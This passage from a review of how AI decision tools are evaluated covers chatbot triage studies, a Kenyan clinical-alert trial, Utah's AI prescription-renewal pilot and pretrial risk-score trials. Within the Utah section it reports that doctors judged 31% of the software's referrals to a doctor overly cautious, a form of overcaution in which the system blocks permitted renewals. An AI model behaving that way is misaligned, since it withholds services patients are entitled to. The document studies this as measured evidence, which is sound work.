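Making the chatbot perfect on complete cases would raise this share from 43.5% to only 45%. If it asked enough questions for 90% of users to give a complete account, the share would be 54.3%. If it wrote more clearly, so that 80% of users followed its right answers, the share would be 58%. An exam measures only the chatbot's 95% accuracy on complete cases, and improving that figure helps least in this example. A test with users also needs a control group, because the same people might have done as well with a web search.

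Developers can design chatbots to ask for the details users leave out. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports four Google studies in which 163 people in total discussed their own health questions with chatbots. In a randomised, blinded comparison, participants rated a chatbot that asked for context as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. The ratings show that people will tolerate the questions, but not that they make better decisions afterwards.

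### The ChatGPT Health triage test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product for health questions, in January 2026. That same month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested whether it could tell how urgently a person needs care. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases, or vignettes, from 30 situations. One version of each situation gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as laboratory results. The researchers ran each vignette in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and gender and sometimes added an obstacle to getting care or a remark that might sway the answer. For each of the 960 messages, ChatGPT Health had to choose one letter:

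- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the doctors' reference answer. It also over-triaged 65% of cases that were safe to monitor at home. Without measurements, the over-triage rate was 95%.

The 52% error rate represents 33 wrong answers out of 64, and Ramaswamy and colleagues report in their supplement that those 64 answers cover only two illnesses. Of the errors, 28 were on an asthma attack and five on diabetic ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health made no errors in 128 answers on four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta). Answers to variants of the same case tend to be right or wrong together, so neither result is strong evidence about emergencies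 in general.

An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the format, telling Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations with follow-up questions and that a single answer to a single message doesn't reflect normal use. The test's instructions did tell the chatbot to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, measured how much the test format affected the results. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so they gave the 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used both the original wording and a rewrite in a patient's voice, and asked for either a single-letter answer or ordinary prose. Two language models then converted the prose answers to letters.

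| Wording | Answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's voice | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's voice | Prose | 78.7% | 50% |

The overall scores barely differ, but the emergency figure triples. Every under-triaged prose answer in the last row was rated C. A typical reply to the ketoacidosis case without measurements told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, see a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. When asked to choose a letter in response to the same message, the models chose D every time.

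Answer format doesn't always shift results in the same direction either. In an earlier experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, which used their own asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could write prose. They first concluded that the format, not the models' ability, caused the failures. They have since withdrawn that general claim, partly because their design can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges score it.

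They also point out that ChatGPT Health itself under-triaged only one of the four emergency vignettes in their plainest variant. This comparison overstates its performance, because on the asthma vignette without measurements, the plain variant was the only one of 16 that it got right. The doctor who audited the re-analysis disputed that the asthma patient needed the emergency department, since the patient could still speak in full sentences. But the version with measurements included raised carbon dioxide in the blood, which Ramaswamy and colleagues, citing asthma guidelines, treat as a sign that breathing may soon fail. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 13 of that version's 16 variants, and the choice of format doesn't make that advice safe.

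The conditional advice in the prose answers could be medically sound if the patient owns a ketone meter, uses it and comes back with the result. Many of the Oxford participants failed at similar steps. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the most important missing experiment is one in which the chatbot can ask questions and receives answers from a fixed script. That experiment would test how well the chatbot asks questions, but researchers would still need real patients to test whether people follow the plan.

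### Warnings to clinicians in Kenya

A chatbot can also advise someone with medical training, who may be better at judging its answers. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three-year diplomas see most patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the notes as the clinician types them and displays a red alert if it detects a serious problem.

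Penda and OpenAI first studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Penda and OpenAI estimated that using the tool at every Penda visit would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

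After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw figures point in the opposite direction, possibly because both groups worked at all 16 clinics but in different proportions. One clinic, for instance, had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

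Reviewers again preferred the records from clinicians with the tool. The odds of an appropriate rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. Better decisions may have changed outcomes little because most patients in primary care recover anyway. When only 2% of treatments fail, preventing a quarter of the failures helps five patients in 1,000. Some of the improvement may also be in the notes rather than the decisions, since the reviewers judged what clinicians wrote down.

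AI Consult may do the most good or harm in rare cases. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits the tool with prompting a referral that confirmed a heart defect. The trial could not measure how often this happens. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or were hospitalized, and Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. They found no sign of harm from the tool but warn that this does not prove it is as safe as care without it.

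### Scoring the fallbacks

When a chatbot can't settle a case, it usually sends the person to a doctor or an emergency department. Testers have to count both the emergencies it misses and the people it refers needlessly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users have an emergency. A cautious chatbot sends 98% of them to the emergency department, along with 30% of everyone else. A less cautious one sends 90% and 10%. The cautious chatbot catches 49 emergencies instead of 45, but causes 285 needless visits instead of 95. A developer who reports only missed emergencies can improve that figure by having the chatbot send more people to hospital.

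*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) measured both under-triage and over-triage. Its results suggest that a chatbot's stated confidence is a poor way to decide when to call in a human. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency.

A disclaimer that tells every user to consult a doctor doesn't help them distinguish urgent cases from minor ones, because it is the same for a cold and a heart attack. Nobody would miss treatment if everyone followed it, but everyone with a cold would need an appointment, and it protects no one if people have learned to skip it. In the Oxford study, both chatbot users and controls tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

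ChatGPT Health also has a crisis message for users at risk of suicide. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, and it appeared in 41 of 224 conversations. In one scenario, the user had already thought of a method. The message appeared in all 16 variants that gave only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 that also included laboratory results and vital signs. Because all seven scenarios involved suicidal thoughts, the test could not show how often the message appears when it isn't needed.

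Escalation to a clinician should be easiest at Penda, where the clinician is already treating the patient. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Yet clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Clinicians' underuse of the tool's advice seems to have been a bigger problem here than automation bias.

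This review shows how good the red alerts were, but not how many serious errors triggered no red alert. To find out, the experts would also have to read a random sample of visits without one.

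## Prescription renewal in Utah: autonomy granted in stages

In Utah, an AI system made by the health technology company Doctronic may eventually renew prescriptions before any doctor has looked at them, whereas Penda's clinicians could ignore their system's warnings. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the programme, which the state announced on 6 January 2026, as the first known American attempt to rely solely on AI for renewals. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so the safeguards come mainly from a contract between the state and the company.

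The programme addresses a real problem, because renewals take up a lot of doctors' time and patients who can't get one may stop taking a drug they need. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company's co-founder Matt Pavelle says missed medication causes 125,000 preventable American deaths a year and attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting the prescription.

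### What the contract allows

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. The parties to its contract with Doctronic signed electronically on 23 and 24 October 2025, although the online copy is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The state's licensing division agreed not to take action against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions without a medical licence, provided the company keeps to the terms, but patients can still sue.

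The permission covers one narrow use, as Konrad and colleagues recommend for AI in general. The software may renew any of 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. The list includes treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. The software may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and the company left out all injectable drugs.

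A request goes through these steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The software checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor.
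4. The software asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. The fallback is weaker at the second step. If the software can't read the label or match the name, it shows a message that it can't help, with an email address for technical support. The patient then has to find a doctor some other way, even if they are almost out of blood-pressure pills.

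Every month, Doctronic must tell the state how many requests the software accepted and denied, how often reviewing doctors agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm it learns a renewal has caused. Either side can end the contract at any time, for any reason. The contract runs for 12 months from signing and allows one extension of up to a year. It expired in late October 2026 unless the state granted that extension.

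### The three review phases

Schedule B of the contract sets out how doctors' involvement shrinks.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, after the fact |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Becker's Hospital Review and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* both report that doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare reports a 10% sample in phase two. The signed contract supports neither claim, although it lets the office's director approve changes in writing.

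Schedule C, the drug list, has nine classes, so a rule of 250 per class would require 2,250 reviewed renewals. The actual rule requires 250 patients for the entire list of 192 drugs. If requests were spread evenly over the list, only six or seven of those patients would be renewing one of its five blood-thinning drugs, and seven cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 35%.

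Schedule B also lists performance measures but sets no passing scores, so the state can decide what counts as a pass after seeing the data. The researchers who tested IDx-DR, by contrast, fixed their targets before they saw any results. The schedule's first measures are the share of requests the software approves, how often doctors agree with it and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Later phases add how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, how satisfied customers are and how long a renewal takes. None of these measures counts injured patients, though the schedule separately promises an annual review that includes clinical outcomes.

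### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the remaining 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed the renewals the first had questioned, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Doctors judged 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

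Out of every 100 requests, the software recommended about two renewals that neither doctor approved and made about nine referrals that doctors thought unnecessary. The state welcomed the extra referrals as caution in a new system.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. The pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began, so unless the state had lengthened that phase, it had probably handled at most about 250 patients. Even 250 requests would include only about 180 recommended renewals and about five that neither doctor approved.

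The 97% figure is generous because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the approval rate but never lower it. Renewals that the first doctor questioned and the second approved made up 6% of all those recommended. If the two doctors are interchangeable and neither knows the other's view, the second should also question roughly 6% that the first approved. Both doctors would then approve only about 85%.

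On the same assumption, two doctors would agree with each other about 88% of the time. This fits a claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with one another. This favours the software, because no system can agree with every doctor when the doctors disagree among themselves.

### Why agreement does not measure harm

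The reviewing doctors judged whether each renewal was appropriate given the information the software had gathered, so they could miss the same things it missed. For example, 1,000 renewals might include ten for patients whose kidneys have worsened without their knowledge, making their usual dose too high. When the software asks about recent changes, these patients report none, so the software and a doctor who reads their answers both approve the renewals. If they also agree on the other 990, agreement is 100%, even though ten people keep taking too much of the drug. If the doctor instead asked for new blood tests from 90 of the other patients, agreement would drop to 91%, even if none of those 90 was in danger.

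The IDx-DR trial avoided this problem by giving its expert readers better photographs than the software had. An equivalent check in Utah would give reviewers the patient's full medical record or have them speak with the patient.

The doctors also work for Doctronic, which wants its software to pass. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, warned of automation bias in a June letter to the medical board. It argued that agreement rates alone don't establish safety and opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence.

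The state has since started an independent review. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) had listed such a review among the missing safeguards in March. Independent reviewers have less reason to be lenient than the company's doctors, and they can check whether the company counted every case. But if they read the same conversations as those doctors, they will have the same gaps in their information. To measure harm, they would need to follow patients' laboratory results and hospital admissions for some months and compare them with those of similar people who renewed through their own doctors.

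The available safety reports are mildly reassuring. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. Where its doctors and software disagreed, Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office thought they were unlikely to harm typical users. Some harms may go unreported, however, because a patient who has a bleed two months after a renewal may never connect the two or see a reason to tell Doctronic.

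Doctronic's evidence from before the launch came from urgent care rather than prescription renewal. In the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Renewal is a different task because it often depends on slow changes that the patient can't feel, while urgent care mostly concerns new complaints that the patient can describe.

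### How many clean renewals would be enough?

Suppose phase one ends with 250 reviewed renewals and no serious errors. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 1,200 in 100,000. If phase two also has none, the upper bound after 1,250 renewals falls to 0.24%, or 240 in 100,000. Both figures assume that each renewal is for a different patient and that reviewers catch every serious error.

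A system that makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 renewals, on average, would have a 78% chance of completing phase one without a serious error and a 29% chance of completing both phases without one.

Whether one in 1,000 is acceptable depends on how often doctors make such errors when they renew prescriptions in the usual way, and the contract does not provide for a comparison group. Suppose the doctors' rate is also one in 1,000. A test would need roughly 10,000 reviewed renewals to rule out a rate twice as high while giving software as good as the doctors an 80% chance of passing. Phases one and two together cover 1,250 patients.

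There is a reasonable case for starting phase two sooner. A doctor still reads every decision and can phone the patient or the pharmacy, and one more month of a drug that someone has taken for years is seldom an emergency. How well this review works depends on how quickly the doctor reads each decision, and Schedule B sets no deadline.

Phase three is a much bigger step, because no doctor will review 90% to 95% of renewals. If the software made 240 serious errors in 100,000 renewals, the monthly samples would contain only 12 to 24 of them. That might be enough to alert the state to a problem, but it would not help the other 216 or more patients.

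Using one threshold for the whole list also makes little sense, because wrongly renewing a blood thinner does far more harm than wrongly renewing vitamin D. A few hundred cases without errors might be enough for vitamin D. For blood thinners, the state would need thousands of cases involving those drugs, or it could permanently keep a doctor in charge of renewing them.

### The medical board's demand

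Schedule B described the pilot as a chance for the board to learn from experience, but the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In a letter of 20 April 2026, it recommended immediate suspension. The board argued that every refill requires clinical judgment because the doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a side effect. It also argued that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years.

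The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that in phase one a licensed doctor approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They kept the power to change or cancel the pilot and invited the board to review the data.

The reply answers the demand for immediate suspension well, because doctors were making the decisions for patients in phase one. It answers the board's broader concern much less well. Officials wrote that the software must show "consistent safety" before phase two can begin, but did not define that phrase.

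### The dispute over health records

Critics also objected that Doctronic doesn't have to see a patient's full medical record. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a drug, but not reliably a recent blood test, a new diagnosis or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, sets out three options. The strictest would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video appointment. The second would require Doctronic to recommend one of these and to record why a patient declined, and the third would change nothing.

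The office chose the second option. It pointed out that ordinary renewals often happen without a full record. Doctors covering for a colleague approve batches of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from their own files. A strict rule could also shut out people with no regular doctor, who may need the service most and who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate the office cites. But the office conceded that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

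Part of the office's reasoning is inconsistent. It argued that a record would add only modest safety because the list already left out the drugs that depend most on recent test results. But the same memo proposed that patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel should have current laboratory values on file before a renewal, and that those on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. It also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. If these drugs need such precautions, the original list included some drugs for which the record matters. The drug-by-drug rules are a better safeguard than the general recommendation, because a patient can decline the recommendation and still get the renewal.

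### Liability and expanding scope

The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible if a renewal causes harm. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that the courts have not settled whether a company behind an AI system has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to yet (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026).

Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the system, but its terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its memo, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. In its slides for the board, the state later listed updated terms among the improvements to the pilot.

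Mello also worries about scope creep, in which a vendor wins approval for a limited product and then changes it substantially with less scrutiny. Pavelle already hopes to add drugs to Doctronic's system, such as the injectable treatments for diabetes and weight loss, once the system has proved safe. His co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors found some of its referrals too cautious.

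Tuning produces a different system from the one the doctors reviewed, so error-free renewals by the earlier, more cautious version would be weak evidence about the tuned one. Unlike the IDx-DR trial, Schedule B doesn't lock the software. It anticipates regular updates and further training, and doesn't require the count of reviewed renewals to restart after an update.

Mello also points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to call patients in and check on other problems. Measuring the software's error rate and its agreement with doctors would not reveal the loss of those visits. The contract preserves some of them by limiting how many times a patient can renew a drug without seeing a clinician.

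### Later pilots

Utah has approved more pilots before learning how Doctronic's software performs without prior review. Since April 2026, a second company, Legion Health, has been testing a chatbot that renews prescriptions for 15 low-risk psychiatric drugs, according to Socialmag's *L'Utah autorise les prescriptions médicales par intelligence artificielle*. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots, which the state announced on 5 October. August AI will renew stable adults' prescriptions for long-term medicines. Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Nolla Health's software can write a patient's first prescription, not just a renewal, for mild to moderate acne.

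Nolla's pilot has even smaller review stages than Doctronic's. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, review those for the next 400 weekly, and then check at least 10% each month. Even if the first stage produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. That risk is easier to accept here because the software can prescribe only eight creams and other skin treatments, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

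The state has also changed how it runs these tests. Nolla met the medical board before approval, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews. August AI and Expect Fitness need written permission from regulators before they reduce human oversight. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that officials have brought in outside evaluators and signed agreements with two large health systems.

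Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises the draft legislation for 2027 that the office published on 24 November. The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed clinician evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient. Doctronic's phase one meets that definition, but the reviews in phases two and three would not, because they happen after the prescription has gone out.

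## Pretrial risk scores: replayed cases and courtroom trials

Judges who use a risk score, like Utah's reviewing doctors, accept or overrule a recommendation from software. A doctor who delays a renewal can phone the patient a month later to check on them, but when a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody can find out whether that person would have returned to court.

Soon after arrest, before any finding of guilt, a judge or court commissioner decides whether to release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, or require cash bail, a deposit the defendant must pay to get out. Some judges can also order detention. Defendants who can't pay bail stay in jail, so even a small bail can have the same effect as a detention order.

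### From a record to a score

Dozens of American jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which researchers developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide for courts, lists nine factors covering the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, any other pending charge, past convictions, past jail or prison sentences and missed hearings. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) says the formula does not use race, ethnicity or geography.

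The PSA produces separate scores for missing a hearing and for a new arrest, and a warning flag for a new violent arrest. The score for missing a hearing uses only four of the factors. If a pending charge, an earlier conviction and an old missed hearing each added one point, and a missed hearing in the past two years added two, a defendant with a pending charge, a conviction and one recent missed hearing would have four points. A table converts the total to a score from 1 to 6, and a local policy converts the scores into a recommendation on release.

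Such a formula is easy to verify, because anyone with the record and the tables can check the result. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits scoring by hand, to avoid human error, and requires continuing quality checks. Validating the score is harder. Arnold Ventures built the PSA from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, but a large national dataset doesn't show that the score works in a particular county. In *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, an external validation, Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025) advised the county to limit its use of the missed-hearing score in decisions about services.

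Many pretrial tools are simple point systems like this one. Models learned from data face the same testing problems, such as the lack of outcomes for people who stayed in jail, and they may not predict much better. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that one city's point system performed about as well as a learned model made of many small decision trees.

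### The missing outcomes

Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, and 12 of those released fail to appear at a hearing, a rate of 20%. Nobody knows how many of the 40 detained defendants would also have failed to appear. If the judge had released everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 12%, if none of those 40 failed to appear, to 52%, if all of them did.

A bigger sample doesn't narrow the range, which is still 12% to 52% with 100,000 defendants in the same proportions. This selective labels problem is more severe than the one hospitals face when early treatment prevents the sepsis an alarm predicted, because detention leaves no outcome to observe.

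An analyst can narrow the range by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. In this example, that might put the total near 20. But the judge may have seen something that isn't in the record. If two defendants have the same convictions, and the judge detains the one who has just threatened to leave the state, the other's return to court is weak evidence of what the detained one would have done.

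The result can depend entirely on what researchers assume about detained defendants. Angelova and colleagues estimated the share of judges in one city who predicted misconduct less well than the city's risk score. Their estimates ranged from 0% to 98% when they assumed first that no detained defendant would have committed misconduct if released, and then that every one would have.

### Replaying New York's cases

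In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tried to estimate what would have happened if New York City had followed an algorithm in pretrial release decisions. They trained a model on cases from 2008 to 2013, using only information available to the judges, and then replayed past cases under its release rule. The main outcome was whether defendants missed court, because New York law required judges to consider that risk.

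One of their methods relies on some judges being more lenient than others and on cases reaching them more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 miss a hearing. Stricter judges release 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 16 miss a hearing. The algorithm then picks the ten defendants with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judges' 90 to detain. If five of those ten missed a hearing, 13 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 16 of the stricter judges' 80. The algorithm has chosen better than the stricter judges, and the comparison uses only observed outcomes.

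This method can only show whom to detain in addition to the people lenient judges already detain, because there are no release outcomes for defendants whom even lenient judges kept in jail. To simulate a complete release rule, Kleinberg and colleagues filled in these missing outcomes using released defendants with similar records. They projected that the algorithm could reduce missed hearings by up to about a quarter without detaining more people, or reduce detention by up to about 40% without more missed hearings.

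The gains are large because the model ranked defendants differently from the judges. Kleinberg and colleagues found similar results in national data and concluded that judges treat irrelevant details as informative. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later analyzed the New York cases and reached a similar but more cautious result. He estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*

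The projections are good evidence that judges' predictions could be improved on, but weaker evidence of what a court would gain by buying a score. The replay assumes that the court always follows the algorithm, but real judges can ignore it. It also assumes that missed hearings are a good measure of what the court cares about, and that people released under the new rule behave like similar people released under the old one.

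Adler, Antoine and Varshney, in *A Line in the Sand*, call for a moratorium on AI in decisions that affect liberty, including whether to release or detain. They also want a simulation or trial run before courts deploy AI for anything else, with artificial data where real data aren't available. That would catch some failures at little expense. But artificial data can't supply the missing outcomes, because whoever creates the data has to decide in advance how often defendants return to court.

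### How decisions change the records

A replay also treats the records as fixed, although decisions made with a model affect the data that later models learn from. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, studied this problem in predictive policing, which uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. They ran a published policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and compared the places it targeted with an estimate of where people used drugs. The estimate suggested that drug use was spread widely across the city, but the algorithm concentrated on the mostly Black and low-income neighbourhoods where police had already recorded most drug offences. When Lum and Isaac simulated extra recorded offences in the targeted places, the algorithm's predictions favoured those places even more strongly.

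For example, two districts might have the same amount of drug crime, but because of past patrols the police have recorded 60 offences in one and 40 in the other. The city has ten patrols, and each records ten offences a year wherever it goes. If the city divides the patrols in proportion to the records, six go to the first district and four to the second, and the new records are again 60 and 40. The forecast looks accurate every year, but the original error remains. If the city instead sends eight patrols to the predicted hot spot, the next year's records are 80 and 20.

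This model would pass a test on held-out records, because those records come from the same patrols as its training data. Lum and Isaac therefore had to find a measure of drug use that didn't depend on the police. Their result applies most directly to offences that police discover by looking for them. Victims report many burglaries regardless of where police patrol, so burglary records should be less affected.

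Pretrial scores use police and court records too. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) found that detention before trial makes a conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants plead guilty. A conviction then adds points to the person's score at the next arrest, so a wrong detention can make them look riskier later. Replaying old cases leaves this effect out.

### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial avoids many of these assumptions because real people make the decisions with and without the score. Researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. In a randomly selected half of first hearings, the commissioner received the PSA and its recommendation, and the lawyers could see them. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that in both halves the commissioner had a police officer's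 sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family. The trial therefore tested what the score added to this information.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the score changed decisions modestly. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest, commissioners released 45% without cash bail when they had the PSA and 58% when they didn't. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

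Outcomes did not measurably change. In the group with the score, 28% of defendants had a new arrest or citation before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group. The groups also did not differ statistically significantly in violent arrests, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have distinguished risk well in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed hearings at similar rates. Bail may also have deterred few people. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without bail but not if given bail, so even a perfect prediction would rarely have led to a useful decision.

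They conclude that the score "simply had no effect", but the data don't support a claim that strong. Among defendants who scored 5, the PSA moved about 13 in every 100 from release to cash bail. If cash bail prevented a new arrest for 5% of those 13, the change would prevent fewer than one new arrest per 100 defendants. A trial would need roughly 70,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. The Dane County results still make a large benefit or a large harm unlikely.

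### Did the score improve decisions?

The same trial can show whether the PSA helped commissioners choose the right people for release, despite the missing outcomes. Suppose commissioners with the score and commissioners without it each see 1,000 defendants. Because defendants are assigned at random, each group contains about the same number of people who would return to court if released without bail. If the commissioners with the score release 620 such people without bail and the others release 600, then about 20 more people avoided unnecessary bail because of the score. Researchers can estimate this number without identifying those people.

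In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues applied this reasoning to interim data from 1,891 first arrests. Commissioners agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but they made about as many wrong decisions as when they didn't. A decision was wrong if it imposed bail on someone who would have behaved well without it, or released without bail someone who then missed a hearing or was arrested again.

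Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated the results of following the PSA's recommendations in every case. Because no court had tried this, they could only calculate ranges. In the group without the score, the PSA's recommendation was cash bail in about 36% of cases, while commissioners imposed it in about 25%. Following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the commissioners' decisions did. For missed hearings, the data favoured commissioners over the score if an unnecessary bail order was counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing, and never favoured the score alone.

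The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to decide. It was harsher than the commissioners and less accurate overall. Newer models might do better, but if tested on the same records, they would still lack the police officer's account and the defence's information.

A trial result also depends on how judges respond to the score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County cases to simulate how the estimated effect on decisions would change if judges gave the PSA more or less weight. A trial of the same formula could produce a different result in a county whose judges usually follow the score.

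How judges' decisions compare with the PSA's recommendations can depend on the setting. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed another randomised trial of the PSA, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. These judges were harsher than the recommendations, whereas in Dane County the commissioners were more lenient than the recommendations. Utah judges required cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of cases when they didn't see the score and 46.1% when they did.

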